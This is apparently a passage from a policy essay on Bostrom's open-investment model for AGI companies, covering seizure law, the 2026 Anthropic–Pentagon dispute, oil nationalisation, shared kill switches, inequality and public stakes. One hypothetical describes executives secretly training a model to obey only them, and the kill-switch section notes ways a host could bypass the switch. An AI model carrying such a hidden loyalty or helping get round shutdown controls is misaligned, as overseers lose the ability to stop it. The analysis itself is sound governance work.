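When the government seizes a company and compensates its shareholders, they receive the value of their shares but lose their influence over the company. A foreign government, for example, might have bought a tenth of AGI Corp so that it could object to dangerous plans. After a seizure, it would have no vote, and the president might be able to freeze the dollars it received. The company would also lose its veto over a dangerous system, which compensation could not restore.

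Market price is a poor measure of control, as Anthropic's special shares show. The founders' Class F share and the Long-Term Benefit Trust's Class T share together control the company, but neither has any claim on profits, so a court might find that they have almost no market value. The state could therefore seize the trust's share, pay full compensation for it, and leave the trust without a purpose.

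### Orders, freezes and blacklists

A government may be able to get an AI company's technology without owning the company. Bostrom notes that under the Defense Production Act, the president can make companies disclose what they can produce and accept "rated" orders, which they must fill before other work. In extreme cases, these powers can include price controls. The original 1950 act also let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that part to expire in 1953.

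A company that fills a rated order under the Defense Production Act gets paid, so its shareholders may lose little money even if its directors no longer control an important decision. It is unclear whether the act could force a company to supply an AI model without its usual restrictions. The Commerce Department's rules let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not accept its regular terms of sale. An AI company could argue that limits on use are part of its terms, and that a model retrained without them is a different product.

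Foreigners whose property a president freezes under emergency economic powers rarely receive compensation. George Paradissiotis, a Cypriot citizen, held options to buy shares in an American energy company when the Treasury decided that he was acting for the Libyan government. His options expired worthless while they were frozen, and in 2002 an appeals court held that this was not a taking. Since 2001 the president has also been able to confiscate some foreign property when the United States is at war or under attack. In 2003 President Bush used this power to take about $1.7 billion from the Iraqi government.

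American owners are largely safe from such freezes, but the government can still refuse to buy from their company and press others to do the same. The Defense Department did this to Anthropic in 2026.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. That autumn, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

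On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei and said the department had other suppliers who would "never hold any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree, or the department would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential.

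A little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred all defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military. In early March he issued formal designations under two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in two courts.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it, which violated the First Amendment, and had denied it the notice and hearing that the Fifth Amendment requires. The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The memorandum relied on the claim that Anthropic had a back door into Claude once the military had installed it, but the government later abandoned that claim.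 Lin also held that the designation before her exceeded Hegseth's powers, because the statute behind it covers sabotage by an adversary. She cancelled the designation and made an earlier injunction permanent, according to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026). The department could still choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit, which heard the challenge to the other designation, refused in April to suspend it while the case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

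The second statute covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the majority considered training Claude to refuse certain tasks to be manipulation, whatever Anthropic's reasons. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges said they had "no quarrel" with the conclusions of the California case and no reason to doubt the company's good intentions.

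The majority's reading seems very broad, since every AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach any government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to it. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

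For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work. It cannot enforce Hegseth's wider ban on doing business with Anthropic, and other agencies may buy Claude.

A company doesn't own the government's future orders, so it generally has no claim for compensation under the takings clause when an agency stops buying. That clause played no part in Anthropic's victory in California. Anthropic won largely because it had criticised the government in public and officials had responded with angry public statements. A company that had refused quietly would have had a much weaker case if officials had also kept their reasons private. Lin's injunction also doesn't compensate Anthropic for business it lost before she ruled.

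Anthropic could afford the dispute because it earns so little from government contracts. A company that depended on defence contracts might have given up its restrictions by the deadline, and then there would have been no seizure or lawsuit.

### How far investors could rely on the law

If the United States openly nationalised AGI Corp, investors from friendly countries could expect roughly the market price, probably after years in court. A president who tried to do this without authority from Congress would probably have to give the company back. These investors could expect more from an American court than a partner in a broken treaty could, so Bostrom is right about money, except in the important cases of hostile states and companies that need a rescue.

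He also wants OGI to give people around the world some influence over AGI, but property law has no such advantage in protecting that influence. If a treaty gave other countries votes in a joint project, Congress could pass a law that made those votes useless. Congress could do the same to the votes of AGI Corp's shareholders by nationalising the company. The shareholders would be paid for their shares, but they would have no more say in what happened next than the treaty partners.

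## Further safeguards against seizure

American courts would mostly protect shareholders' money, and only after a seizure. Bostrom therefore wants measures that would discourage a government from seizing AGI Corp, and that investors could trust before buying shares. He thinks an AGI company may be more vulnerable to seizure than a defence contractor. Its profits and military importance would tempt a government, it would employ few people relative to its value, and it might be blamed for job losses elsewhere. National security would also give the government a ready excuse.

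Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that the first project to develop superintelligence might quickly automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, build its own army and disarm every other military power without bloodshed. Forethought calls this speculative, but a president who believed even part of it might want to control the company as well as tax it.

### When governments seize oil companies

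Most of the evidence on seizure comes from oil and mining. Before a foreign company drills, the host government needs its money and skills and offers it good terms. Once the wells exist, the company can't take them away, so the government can demand more. The economist Raymond Vernon described this "obsolescing bargain" in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). In *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (2004), Eden, Lenway and Schuler call it the best-known model of relations between multinational companies and host governments.

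Seizing an oil company usually wastes money, because multinationals tend to run the fields more efficiently. A government could instead leave the company in charge and raise taxes when the oil price rises. But *Determinants of Expropriation in the Oil Sector* (Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin, 2008) argues that the company cannot commit to paying high taxes and the government cannot commit to leaving the company in charge. No court can force the government to keep the deal, so it will do so only while it expects to gain more from future production than from seizure.

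Suppose a company normally earns $100 billion a year and pays $30 billion of it in tax. If the government seizes the company, it gets this year's whole profit, but under state management later profits fall to $20 billion a year. The government gains $70 billion now and loses $10 billion in every later year. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, those losses are worth $200 billion today, so the government loses more than it gains. But if the company earns $1 trillion in one extraordinary year and pays $300 billion in tax, the government gains $700 billion by seizing it that year, while the later losses are still worth $200 billion.

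The historical record fits this reasoning. VoxEU's *High Oil Prices and the Return of Resource Nationalism*, a summary by the same three economists, counts 73 nationalisations of foreign-owned oil producers between 1960 and 2002. Most took place in the 1970s, when prices were very high, and there were almost none in the 1980s and 1990s. The published study, *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin, 2011), extends the data to 2006 and finds that governments were more likely to nationalise when prices were high and political institutions were weak. The result also holds within countries, so the same country is more likely to seize oil companies when its leaders face fewer checks.

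Mahdavi (2014) studied 65 oil-producing countries between 1945 and 2005 and also found that prices and institutions mattered. Governments were more likely to nationalise after other countries had done so, and when they thought the companies were keeping an unfair share of the revenue. According to ISEP, an energy policy group at Johns Hopkins University, the Shah of Iran accepted a higher tax rate from Western oil companies as a fair deal in 1971, but the companies then offered Saudi Arabia, Iraq and the Emirates better terms. The Shah demanded a new arrangement and took complete control of the industry in 1973. Mahdavi found that companies could reduce the risk of nationalisation by proposing new terms themselves. This suggests that AGI Corp might do well to offer the public a larger share of its profits before anyone demands it.

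### How far oil resembles AI

A data centre, like an oil field, is expensive and hard to move, but its chips and the models that run on them become outdated within a few years. A government that seized an AI company today would soon need new investment, and the company's researchers could resign. The obsolescing bargain seems weaker in industries like this. The political scientist Stephen Kobrin found in 1987 that it did not generally apply to manufacturing, where foreign companies kept bringing in new technology that the host country needed.

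AI companies could lose this protection when they most needed it. If AGI could do the research and run the business, the government would no longer depend on the company's staff or on future investors. In the example above, the yearly loss from state management would shrink from $10 billion towards zero, and even a modest windfall would make seizure worthwhile for the government.

The oil studies can't show how likely the United States is to seize an AI company, because they cover foreign-owned companies, often in countries with far weaker courts and legislatures, whereas AGI Corp would be American. The finding about changes within countries is more relevant, because investors would have to judge how strong American institutions will be when AGI arrives, which may be during an emergency.

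Oil companies have found one defence that Bostrom doesn't list. FREE Policy Briefs' *Institutional Resource Curse* reports that when expropriation became a realistic option, companies "backloaded" their contracts. In a backloaded deal, more of the host's benefits come later, so it always has something to lose by seizing the project. AGI Corp could promise the government payments that rise each year. However, it could not easily delay its investment, because a company racing to build AGI has to spend early.

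### Pledges, lobbying and holding companies

The easiest of Bostrom's measures is a public pledge by the president or other leaders to respect the company's property. A president who secretly planned a seizure could still make the pledge, and the next president could ignore it. Bostrom considers it better than nothing and wants leaders to repeat it periodically. Repetition might make the pledge more useful than it looks, because investors would notice if a new president refused to make it.

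AGI Corp could also pay for lobbying and public relations, which would cost little compared with its computing bills. Lobbying works well for defence contractors partly because they employ so many voters. Lockheed Martin has more than 120,000 employees, and a member of Congress who hurts the company may cause a factory in their district to close. AGI Corp could offer few jobs. Bostrom suggests that it might appeal to fear of China instead. A government persuaded by that argument might decide not to shut the company down, but it might also decide that the company is too important to leave in private hands.

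Bostrom's legal measures include having overseas holding companies own some of the company's intellectual property, an idea he takes from oil and mining firms. An oil company often owns a foreign project through a subsidiary in a third country that has an investment treaty with the host. If the host seizes the project, the subsidiary can bring a claim before an international tribunal instead of the host's own courts. ConocoPhillips brought such a claim through Dutch subsidiaries after it lost its Venezuelan projects in 2007. In 2019 a tribunal awarded it about $8.7 billion, which it then spent years trying to collect.

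AGI Corp would find this hard to copy. The United States has no modern investment treaty with the Netherlands, Britain or China. A government that took over the American company could also order the company's foreign subsidiaries to hand over their patents and code. Even if the United States signed a new treaty, a later Congress could override it.

### Data centres and model weights abroad

If AGI Corp kept 40 per cent of its computing power in other countries, a government that seized the company might get only the other 60 per cent. Bostrom hopes this would make a seizure less attractive. The company could choose the sites, but it would need export permission for the chips and would have to pay for security at each site.

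This protects computers better than it protects models. Model weights are a file, so the government could obtain the whole model by seizing a single copy in the United States. To prevent that, the company would have to keep every usable copy abroad, and its American researchers would have to work on the model remotely. Each foreign site would also be another place from which the weights could be stolen. If every site had a 3 per cent chance of a theft in a given year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one theft across six sites would be about 17 per cent (1 − 0.97⁶).

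AGI Corp would depend less on one government but would now depend on several, and the other countries might also seize what was on their territory without waiting for the United States to break its promises. A country that had attracted a $50 billion data centre with cheap power and low taxes would be in the position Vernon described once the building was finished.

### Nine countries with keys

Bostrom's most unusual proposal is to fit data centres in the United States with remote kill switches that other countries jointly control. Each of M countries holds a cryptographic key, a secret number that lets it sign messages nobody else can forge. The countries send signed approvals at regular intervals, and the data centres run only as long as at least N arrive each time. Shutting them down therefore requires at least M − N + 1 countries to withhold approval.

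If there are nine countries and the data centres need approval from at least four to run, they stop only if at least six countries refuse. That is two-thirds of the countries, the fraction Bostrom uses as an example. The data centres would stay off until the countries were satisfied that the United States was respecting their contractual rights.

Raising the minimum number of approvals gives each country more power but makes accidents more likely. Suppose the countries send approvals daily, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of failing to send one because of a technical fault.

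| Approvals needed | Refusals that stop the data centres | Chance of an accidental stop on any day |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 9 | 6 | About one in a million |
| 7 of 9 | 3 | 0.8% |
| 9 of 9 | 1 | 37% |

If the system needed approval from seven of the nine key holders, it would stop by accident about three times a year. If it needed only four, accidental stops would be extremely rare, but the United States could seize the company and keep the data centres running with the support of any four key holders. China would have little reason to feel protected if four of the nine were close American allies. A requirement high enough to reassure China would probably alarm the United States.

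The host would also physically control the buildings. Its engineers could try to remove the switch, or copy the model to data centres that didn't have one. To prevent this, the switch would have to be built into the chips, and most of the country's other large data centres would need it too, including those of AGI Corp's competitors. Bostrom describes the scheme in a paragraph and does not discuss these problems.

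The switch also creates security risks. A hacker could shut down American AI without six countries' consent by blocking their messages or exploiting a flaw in the software that receives them. The key holders might also be tempted to use the switch in a dispute about trade or territory. If American hospitals and armed forces relied on AGI Corp, few presidents would accept these risks. Investors would probably have little reason to fear a government that did.

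### Influential shareholders

Bostrom puts more weight on his remaining measure, share ownership by political and economic elites. He compares it to multinationals bringing in prominent local families as co-investors when they build infrastructure in countries where the rule of law is uncertain.

Companies take local partners because they expect this to help protect them from seizure, at least in some conditions. In 2000 the management scholar Witold Henisz studied 3,389 foreign manufacturing operations in 112 countries. He found that political danger encouraged companies to take local partners, but less so when a partner could easily use its political influence against them. His study is evidence about what companies believe, but it doesn't directly measure how often governments seize their property.

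Local partners can also become a liability. In the 1990s, investors in Paiton I, a $2.5 billion coal-fired power station in Indonesia, included a local company with links to President Suharto's family. After Suharto fell in 1998, the state electricity company went to court to escape the contract, and the investors eventually accepted a price about 40 per cent lower. The economist Raymond Fisman estimated in 2001 that up to a quarter of a well-connected company's value came from its connections to Suharto, and so depended on his staying in power.

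AGI Corp's shareholders would be less exposed to a single leader's fall if they came from both main parties and many countries. But interviews with more than 130 foreign investors in Ukraine, Moldova and Romania suggest that investors of one nationality protest against broken contracts more effectively when the foreign investor community is less diverse. If a hundred governments had small holdings in AGI Corp, each might wait for another to complain.

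Influential shareholders could also make deals that protect only themselves. A government might compensate its domestic supporters generously, or give them positions in the nationalised project. An official with $10 million of stock might accept losing it all in return for a share of control over AGI. So I think elite ownership would protect the company better against a popular campaign for punitive taxes than against a president who wanted the technology.

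### Stopping a company without seizing it

Bostrom suggests combining several measures for the greatest protection. If they work, they may also make it harder for the government to stop a dangerous system.

| Measure | Possible effect on the power to stop a dangerous system |
|---|---|
| Pledges | The company can call a safety order a broken promise |
| Lobbying | The company can use the same lobbyists against safety rules |
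| Holding companies and treaties | Investors may demand payment for a shutdown |
| Assets abroad | A copy may keep running in another country |
| Shared keys | The host can still switch the data centres off, but it may be unable to run them itself in an emergency |
| Influential shareholders | Powerful people lose money if the company has to stop |

Investors have already used a treaty to challenge a shutdown ordered by a government. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany decided to close all its nuclear power stations by 2022. The Swedish company Vattenfall sued in the German courts and brought a claim under the Energy Charter Treaty. In 2021 Germany agreed to pay about €2.4 billion to Vattenfall and three other companies to settle the disputes. Germany kept the power to close the reactors, but a poorer or more hesitant government might have delayed because of the cost.

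The best reply to this objection is that regulating a company's conduct is different from taking its owners' property. Under OGI, the United States would keep its powers over products and development and give up only its power to expropriate. An order is easier to recognise as regulation if the government gains no shares or money from it, every company with a similar system must obey the same rule, and the company knows what it must do to get the order lifted. The government gained no shares from its June 2026 order against Anthropic. But the order applied to only one company and gave no details of the government's concern, so it would have done little to reassure investors.

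A government can use regulation as a pretext for seizing a company. In 2006 a Russian environmental agency threatened to withdraw the licence for Sakhalin-2, an oil and gas project led by Shell. That December, as VoxEU recounts, Shell had to sell a stake of 50 per cent plus one share to Gazprom, the state gas company. The environmental damage may have been real, but President Putin treated the dispute as largely settled once Gazprom had control. In 2007 Kazakhstan cited environmental violations when it suspended the Italian company Eni's work on the Kashagan oil field. A rule that keeps the same safety standards in force after the state acquires a company would be a useful protection, because a government would then gain less by inventing a danger.

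The distinction is also weak when a safety order is permanent. Bostrom's model allows a halt "until certain safety and security standards are met". If nobody can meet them, the shares may become worthless. A promise against expropriation that covered such orders would conflict with the power to ban a dangerous system, so the promise would have to exempt genuine safety orders, and someone independent would have to decide which orders were genuine.

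In some cases the danger may come from the people in control. Suppose officials discovered that AGI Corp's executives had secretly trained a model to obey only them. If the government only banned its release, the executives would still have the model. The government would have to remove them and secure the weights, which would closely resemble a seizure. A court could appoint a temporary administrator while the shareholders kept their claim on profits, but investors might doubt that the government would honor that claim, because it took the profits of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac after putting them into conservatorship.

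The safeguards would also bind people who had no part in agreeing to them. After AGI arrives, voters might decide that no private company should own it. If an earlier government had promised compensation, they could still nationalise the company and pay. If it had given nine countries control of the data centres, no election or constitutional amendment could regain that control without those countries' agreement. Governments routinely bind their successors by borrowing, and voters benefit because lenders trust governments to honour the debt, but a loan does not let foreign states switch off part of the economy.

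An expiry date would limit the problem. For example, the United States could give the keys for five years and let Congress decide whether to renew the arrangement. This would suit a model that Bostrom intends for an intermediate period, but it would not reassure investors who expected most of the profits to come after then.

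## How the gains would be shared

Safeguards against seizure protect whoever owns AGI Corp when the profits arrive, and most people in the world own few shares or none. Bostrom still thinks open investment would spread the gains more evenly than nationalisation. If the US government owned the only AGI project and ran it for Americans, it would exclude about 95.8 per cent of the world's people, who produce about three-quarters of the world's output. Under OGI, savers in any country could own part of the company.

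He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. It is calculated from the Lorenz curve, which plots the share of the total owned by the poorest 10 per cent of people, the poorest 20 per cent, and so on. If B is the area under the curve, the coefficient is 1 − 2B.

OGI is somewhat more equal than nationalisation when measured by the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (perfect equality) to 1. If all Americans owned a project equally and nobody else owned any of it, the Lorenz curve would stay at zero until it reached the last 4.2 per cent of the world's people, then rise in a straight line to 1. The area under it would be 0.042 ÷ 2 = 0.021, so the coefficient would be 1 − 2 × 0.021 = 0.958. The coefficient for world wealth is about 0.89. Bostrom guesses 0.90 to 0.92 for shares,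 because the rich own an even larger part of the stock market than of other wealth. In the United States, for example, the top 1 per cent own about 35 per cent of all wealth but 54 per cent of public equities.

Bostrom claims this only for "at least one common measure of inequality", and another measure gives the opposite result. If every American had an equal stake, the best-off 1 per cent of the world's people would own about 24 per cent of the project (1 ÷ 4.2). The richest 1 per cent now own almost half of the world's wealth, and probably more than half of its shares. So OGI would include savers in many more countries, while nationalisation would take more from the very rich and give it to ordinary Americans. Bostrom thinks it optimistic to assume that all Americans would have equal stakes, since the project might not stay under democratic control.

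His estimate also assumes that people would own AGI Corp in the same proportions as they own shares in general. Anthropic's founders own about an eighth of their company. If a few founders owned an eighth of AGI Corp and the remaining shares were distributed as shares are worldwide, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.875 × (1 − 0.91), or about 0.921. OGI therefore keeps most of its advantage in money even when the founders are very rich.

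### The same calculation for votes

Bostrom applies the comparison to influence as well as money. He does not calculate a separate figure for votes, but his method can be used to find one. Suppose a few founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes, as at Anthropic, and everyone else holds the remaining votes in proportion to their shares. The founders are too few to take up visible width on the graph, so the curve for everyone else shrinks to 49.9 per cent of its height. The coefficient becomes 1 − 0.499 × (1 − 0.91), or about 0.955, almost the same as for the nationalised project.

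| Coefficient for shares in general | Profits, if founders own an eighth | Votes, if founders have 50.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.913 | 0.950 |
| 0.91 | 0.921 | 0.955 |
| 0.92 | 0.930 | 0.960 |

At the top of Bostrom's range, the votes would be slightly less equal than in a project owned by all Americans, where the figure is 0.958. The calculation leaves out the four directors elected by Anthropic's trust, so power is even more concentrated than it shows.

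In a footnote, Bostrom compares index fund managers with elected politicians, because in both cases many people choose a few to act for them. The comparison is reasonable, since dissatisfied savers can move their money, but it does not extend to founders who hold a majority of the votes, because nobody else can dismiss them. Whether OGI would share influence more fairly therefore depends on voting rules that Bostrom does not specify.

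### Taxes and foreign aid

Bostrom expects taxes to widen OGI's advantage substantially, because the host country and the shareholders' own countries would tax the profits and spend the money on their citizens. Most of this revenue would probably go to the United States. Suppose foreigners own 40 per cent of AGI Corp and it earns $1 trillion. The federal government takes 21 per cent in corporate tax, or $210 billion. If the company pays out the rest, foreign shareholders receive $316 billion in dividends. The United States usually withholds 15 to 30 per cent of that, or another $47 billion to $95 billion. Shareholders' own governments can tax what remains, though many give credit for the American tax.

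A country whose people own no shares would collect no tax on those dividends. If the United States spent its revenue on its own citizens, the money would reach 4.2 per cent of the world's people, the same share as a nationalised project's profits. So taxes would make the gains more equal within rich countries but might not change the world figure much.

Foreign aid could spread the gains to everyone else. Bostrom suggests that a country with a large share of the gains could pay for a worldwide handout with a fraction of 1 per cent of its GDP. If AI made American output ten times as large, half of one per cent of it would be about $1.5 trillion a year, or more than $2,000 for each of the world's poorest 700 million people.

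As the United States has grown richer, it has given a smaller share of its national income in foreign aid, falling from more than 0.5% in the early 1960s to about 0.25% in 2023. In 2025 the Trump administration closed USAID, the country's main aid agency. A small percentage of an enormous income could still be a large sum, but poor countries would have no right to it.

### Would a tiny share be enough?

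If superintelligence opens up the resources of space, even a tiny share might satisfy any need a person could have. Bostrom imagines someone who ends up with 1,000 galaxies and gives away 0.1 per cent, or one galaxy. Its 100 billion stars, divided among 8 billion people, would come to about 12 each. He thinks it plausible that at least one of the large investors in today's leading AI companies is that generous. On this view, moving closer to OGI would achieve little.

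Bostrom sees several weaknesses in the argument. The universe may not be available to us, for example because we live in a computer simulation or others have a claim to it. People who are generous today may behave differently after such an upheaval. Many people and governments also care about how much they have relative to others, so ten solar systems would not reassure a state whose rival had a thousand galaxies. A government deciding whether to race for AGI may find the scenario too fantastic to rely on, whereas it can see its shares rise in value.

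The argument also fails if the gains are large but not astronomical. If AI only tripled incomes in a few countries, there would be no vast surplus to give away, and it would matter a great deal who owned the companies.

### The windfall objection

Wei Dai, a cryptographer whose work influenced Bitcoin, objected in the LessWrong comments that OGI legitimises huge gains for people who have made the world less safe. He had turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic's first funding round because he did not want to signal that starting another AI laboratory was a good idea, or that Anthropic's leaders were likely to be careful enough. That round valued Anthropic at $1 billion. By the time of the listing it was worth about 1,500 times as much, although it had issued many new shares since.

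Dai thinks that the founders and early investors of AI companies have increased the risk of human extinction. Under OGI they would keep extremely high returns, or extra influence over the future, and he finds this hard to accept as a matter of both fairness and incentives. He also thinks the paper should have discussed the question.

Bostrom replied that in most of the economy, what people earn has little to do with how they affect the risk of extinction. Those who invested time or money in AI companies did so under the existing rules, and he thinks there should be a presumption against confiscating their gains afterwards. He suggested that people who disapprove could give them less moral praise instead.

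This is a good answer to anyone who wants to punish past investors. It is a weaker answer to the point about incentives, because a government could announce a new rule that applied only to future gains. Opening a company to the public would not redistribute the early gains either, since new buyers pay the full price. If Anthropic's value rose from $1.5 trillion at the listing to $10 trillion, people who bought at the listing would have nearly seven times their money. Any shares the earliest investors had kept would rise by the same multiple, from a price already far above what they had paid.

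Another LessWrong reader thought open investment could work, but only if regulators made the companies spend most of the money on safety research instead of enriching their owners, and if the existing owners' shares were diluted or redistributed on a massive scale. Bostrom would regard some forms of this dilution or redistribution as expropriation.

### Where a tax becomes a seizure

In his reply to Dai, Bostrom said that governments could make outcomes more equal within the model, for example by adding a 10 per cent tax on incomes or capital gains above $1 trillion. This would affect almost nobody. At the offer price, one Anthropic founder's 240 million shares were worth about $20 billion. Even if the price rose fiftyfold and the founder sold everything in a single year, the gain would fall just short of the threshold.

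The rate alone is a poor test of whether a tax is confiscatory, although Bostrom would apply the word only to rates approaching 100 per cent. From 1951 to 1963 the top American income tax rate was at least 91 per cent, and investors did not generally conclude that private property was ending. A 30 per cent tax on one company that had angered the president would frighten them much more. It matters whether investors could have known the rule before they invested, and whether other companies with similar profits pay the same.

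Britain's windfall tax of 1997 is an intermediate case. The new Labour government thought its predecessors had sold the state utilities too cheaply. To estimate what each company had been worth, it multiplied the company's average annual profit in the first years after the sale by nine. It then subtracted the sale price and took 23 per cent of the difference. A company that had sold for £1 billion and earned £200 million a year would have paid £184 million. The tax raised about £5 billion. It was retrospective and aimed at particular companies, but Labour had promised it before the election, anyone could check the formula, and the government took no shares or votes in the companies.

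An AI company could instead agree to such a formula before it made the profits. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposed that companies promise to give away a rising share of any extreme profits. In one illustrative version, a company would give away none of its profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent of profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of output, 20 per cent of profits between 1 and 10 per cent, and half of anything above that. A company whose profits equalled 5 per cent of world output would give away about a sixth of them.

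The clause fits OGI well, because investors would know the terms when they bought their shares and the money could go to people in any country. It would need to be a binding contract with someone able to enforce it, because otherwise a board could abandon the promise once it became expensive.

### Governments as shareholders

The American debate in 2025 and 2026 has been more about government shareholdings than taxes, though the two have similar effects on profits. With corporate tax at 21 per cent, a government that also owns 5 per cent of a company is entitled to 5 per cent of the remaining 79 per cent of profits, or about 25 per cent in total. If it owns half the company, its total is 60.5 per cent. Before 2018 the corporate tax rate was 35 per cent, and the government would need to own about 18 per cent of a company to receive as much today.

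Unlike a tax, shares can carry votes, but they provide no cash until the company pays a dividend or the government sells them.

| Proposal | Is it voluntary? | Government's votes | Relation to OGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, about 10% | Formally, but under pressure | Mostly has to follow the board | Compatible if the company was free to refuse |
| OpenAI's reported offer, 5% | For OpenAI, under political pressure | None reported | Compatible for companies that agree |
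| Trump's "partnership" | Not settled | Not settled | Depends on the terms |
| Sanders's bill, 50% | No | Half of every share class, and board seats | Expropriation in Bostrom's broad sense |
| A public fund that buys shares at the market price | Yes | The same as other buyers | Part of the model |

According to *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026), the US government invested $8.9 billion in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025 and received about 10 per cent of its common stock. Most of the money came from grants Intel had already won under the CHIPS Act of 2022, and the government got the shares well below their market price. Two weeks earlier, Trump had demanded that Intel's chief executive resign, so the company's consent was not entirely free.

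According to Intel, the government has no seat on its board and must vote with the directors on most matters. The government's stake therefore gave the public a financial interest in Intel but little independent say in how it is run, and the directors can usually count on the government's tenth of the votes. Trump said in May 2026 that he should have asked for more.

### OpenAI's offer and Trump's partnership

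OpenAI proposed a "public wealth fund" in April 2026 that would give every citizen, including those with no investments, a stake in growth driven by AI. On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested giving the government 5 per cent of the company. Avcioglu adds that Altman wanted other leading developers, such as Anthropic, Google and Meta, to hand over stakes of the same size through a government fund. It was unclear whether those companies would agree.

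At OpenAI's March valuation, 5 per cent of the company was worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 for each American. If the fund paid out a twentieth of its value every year, each person would get about $6 a year. Adding 5 per cent of Anthropic at its offer price would raise the annual payment to about $17. These payments are small beside the fortunes that Dai complained about, though they would grow if the companies' value rose.

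The reported offer includes no votes or board seats. Ordinary shares would not let the government choose OpenAI's directors anyway, because the OpenAI Foundation appoints them all.

OpenAI's shareholders might accept the dilution as insurance. Ignoring other effects, giving away 5 per cent is worthwhile for them if it reduces the chance of losing the whole company by more than about five percentage points. Mahdavi found that this kind of offer could protect oil companies. However, OpenAI made its offer in the same weeks that the government was holding up GPT-5.6 and had shut off Anthropic's best models. A company in that position may hope for gentler regulation in return, and its rivals may not feel free to refuse the same terms.

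Trump has been enthusiastic about a government stake but has not committed to a plan. AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that a stake "almost becomes a partnership with the American public", and he has elsewhere called the idea "a beautiful thing". TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* cites a Semafor report that his officials disagree about how to hold the shares. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants to put them into "Trump accounts", which are investment accounts for American children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick prefers a sovereign wealth fund.

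Whether the shares go into children's accounts or a fund affects control as well as money. Children's accounts would spread the votes across millions of holders unless one manager cast them all, while a fund would give a few officials one large block of votes.

Anthropic has been open to similar ideas, according to AP, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written about ways to pay for a universal basic income. Neither amounts to an offer of shares. Artvoice's *OpenAI Has Proposed Giving The US Government A 5% Stake* quotes an unnamed source who said Anthropic and the administration had not discussed a stake.

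### Half of every AI company

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825) in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. The bill applies to companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI services, data centres, chips and other computing equipment, or advanced robots. Each would have to issue enough new shares to give a federal fund 50 per cent of every share class. Existing shareholders would keep their shares but own half as much of the company as before. A company such as Google, whose other businesses are much larger than the threshold, would first have to separate them from its AI business within 90 days.

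Seven commissioners would manage the fund. The president would appoint them, with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The commissioners would vote the fund's shares and place as many directors on each company's board as those votes allowed. The U.S. Senate's text would let these directors put workers' welfare, public safety and the environment ahead of the company's financial interests, even if its charter or state law said otherwise.

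At Anthropic, the fund would get half of the founders' special share class and half of the ordinary votes. Because many small shareholders never vote, that would usually be enough to choose three of the seven directors. The fund would also get a second Class T share, matching the one held by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects the other four directors. Neither could then choose those four without the other's agreement, so the trust would lose its control of the board and the two could deadlock.

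Sanders's bill also applies whenever a company issues more shares, although he calls the levy one-time. For each new share, including those it gives to staff, the company would have to issue another to the fund. This would discourage investment. If private investors put $10 billion into a new data centre and keep only half of the value it adds to the company, they profit only if it adds more than $20 billion. Companies would probably borrow more instead, which would give lenders more power and leave the companies more vulnerable in a downturn.

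Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth nearly $7 trillion. Paying out 5 per cent a year would provide about $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American. He promises each American about that much, which would leave little for the health care, education and housing he also wants to support.

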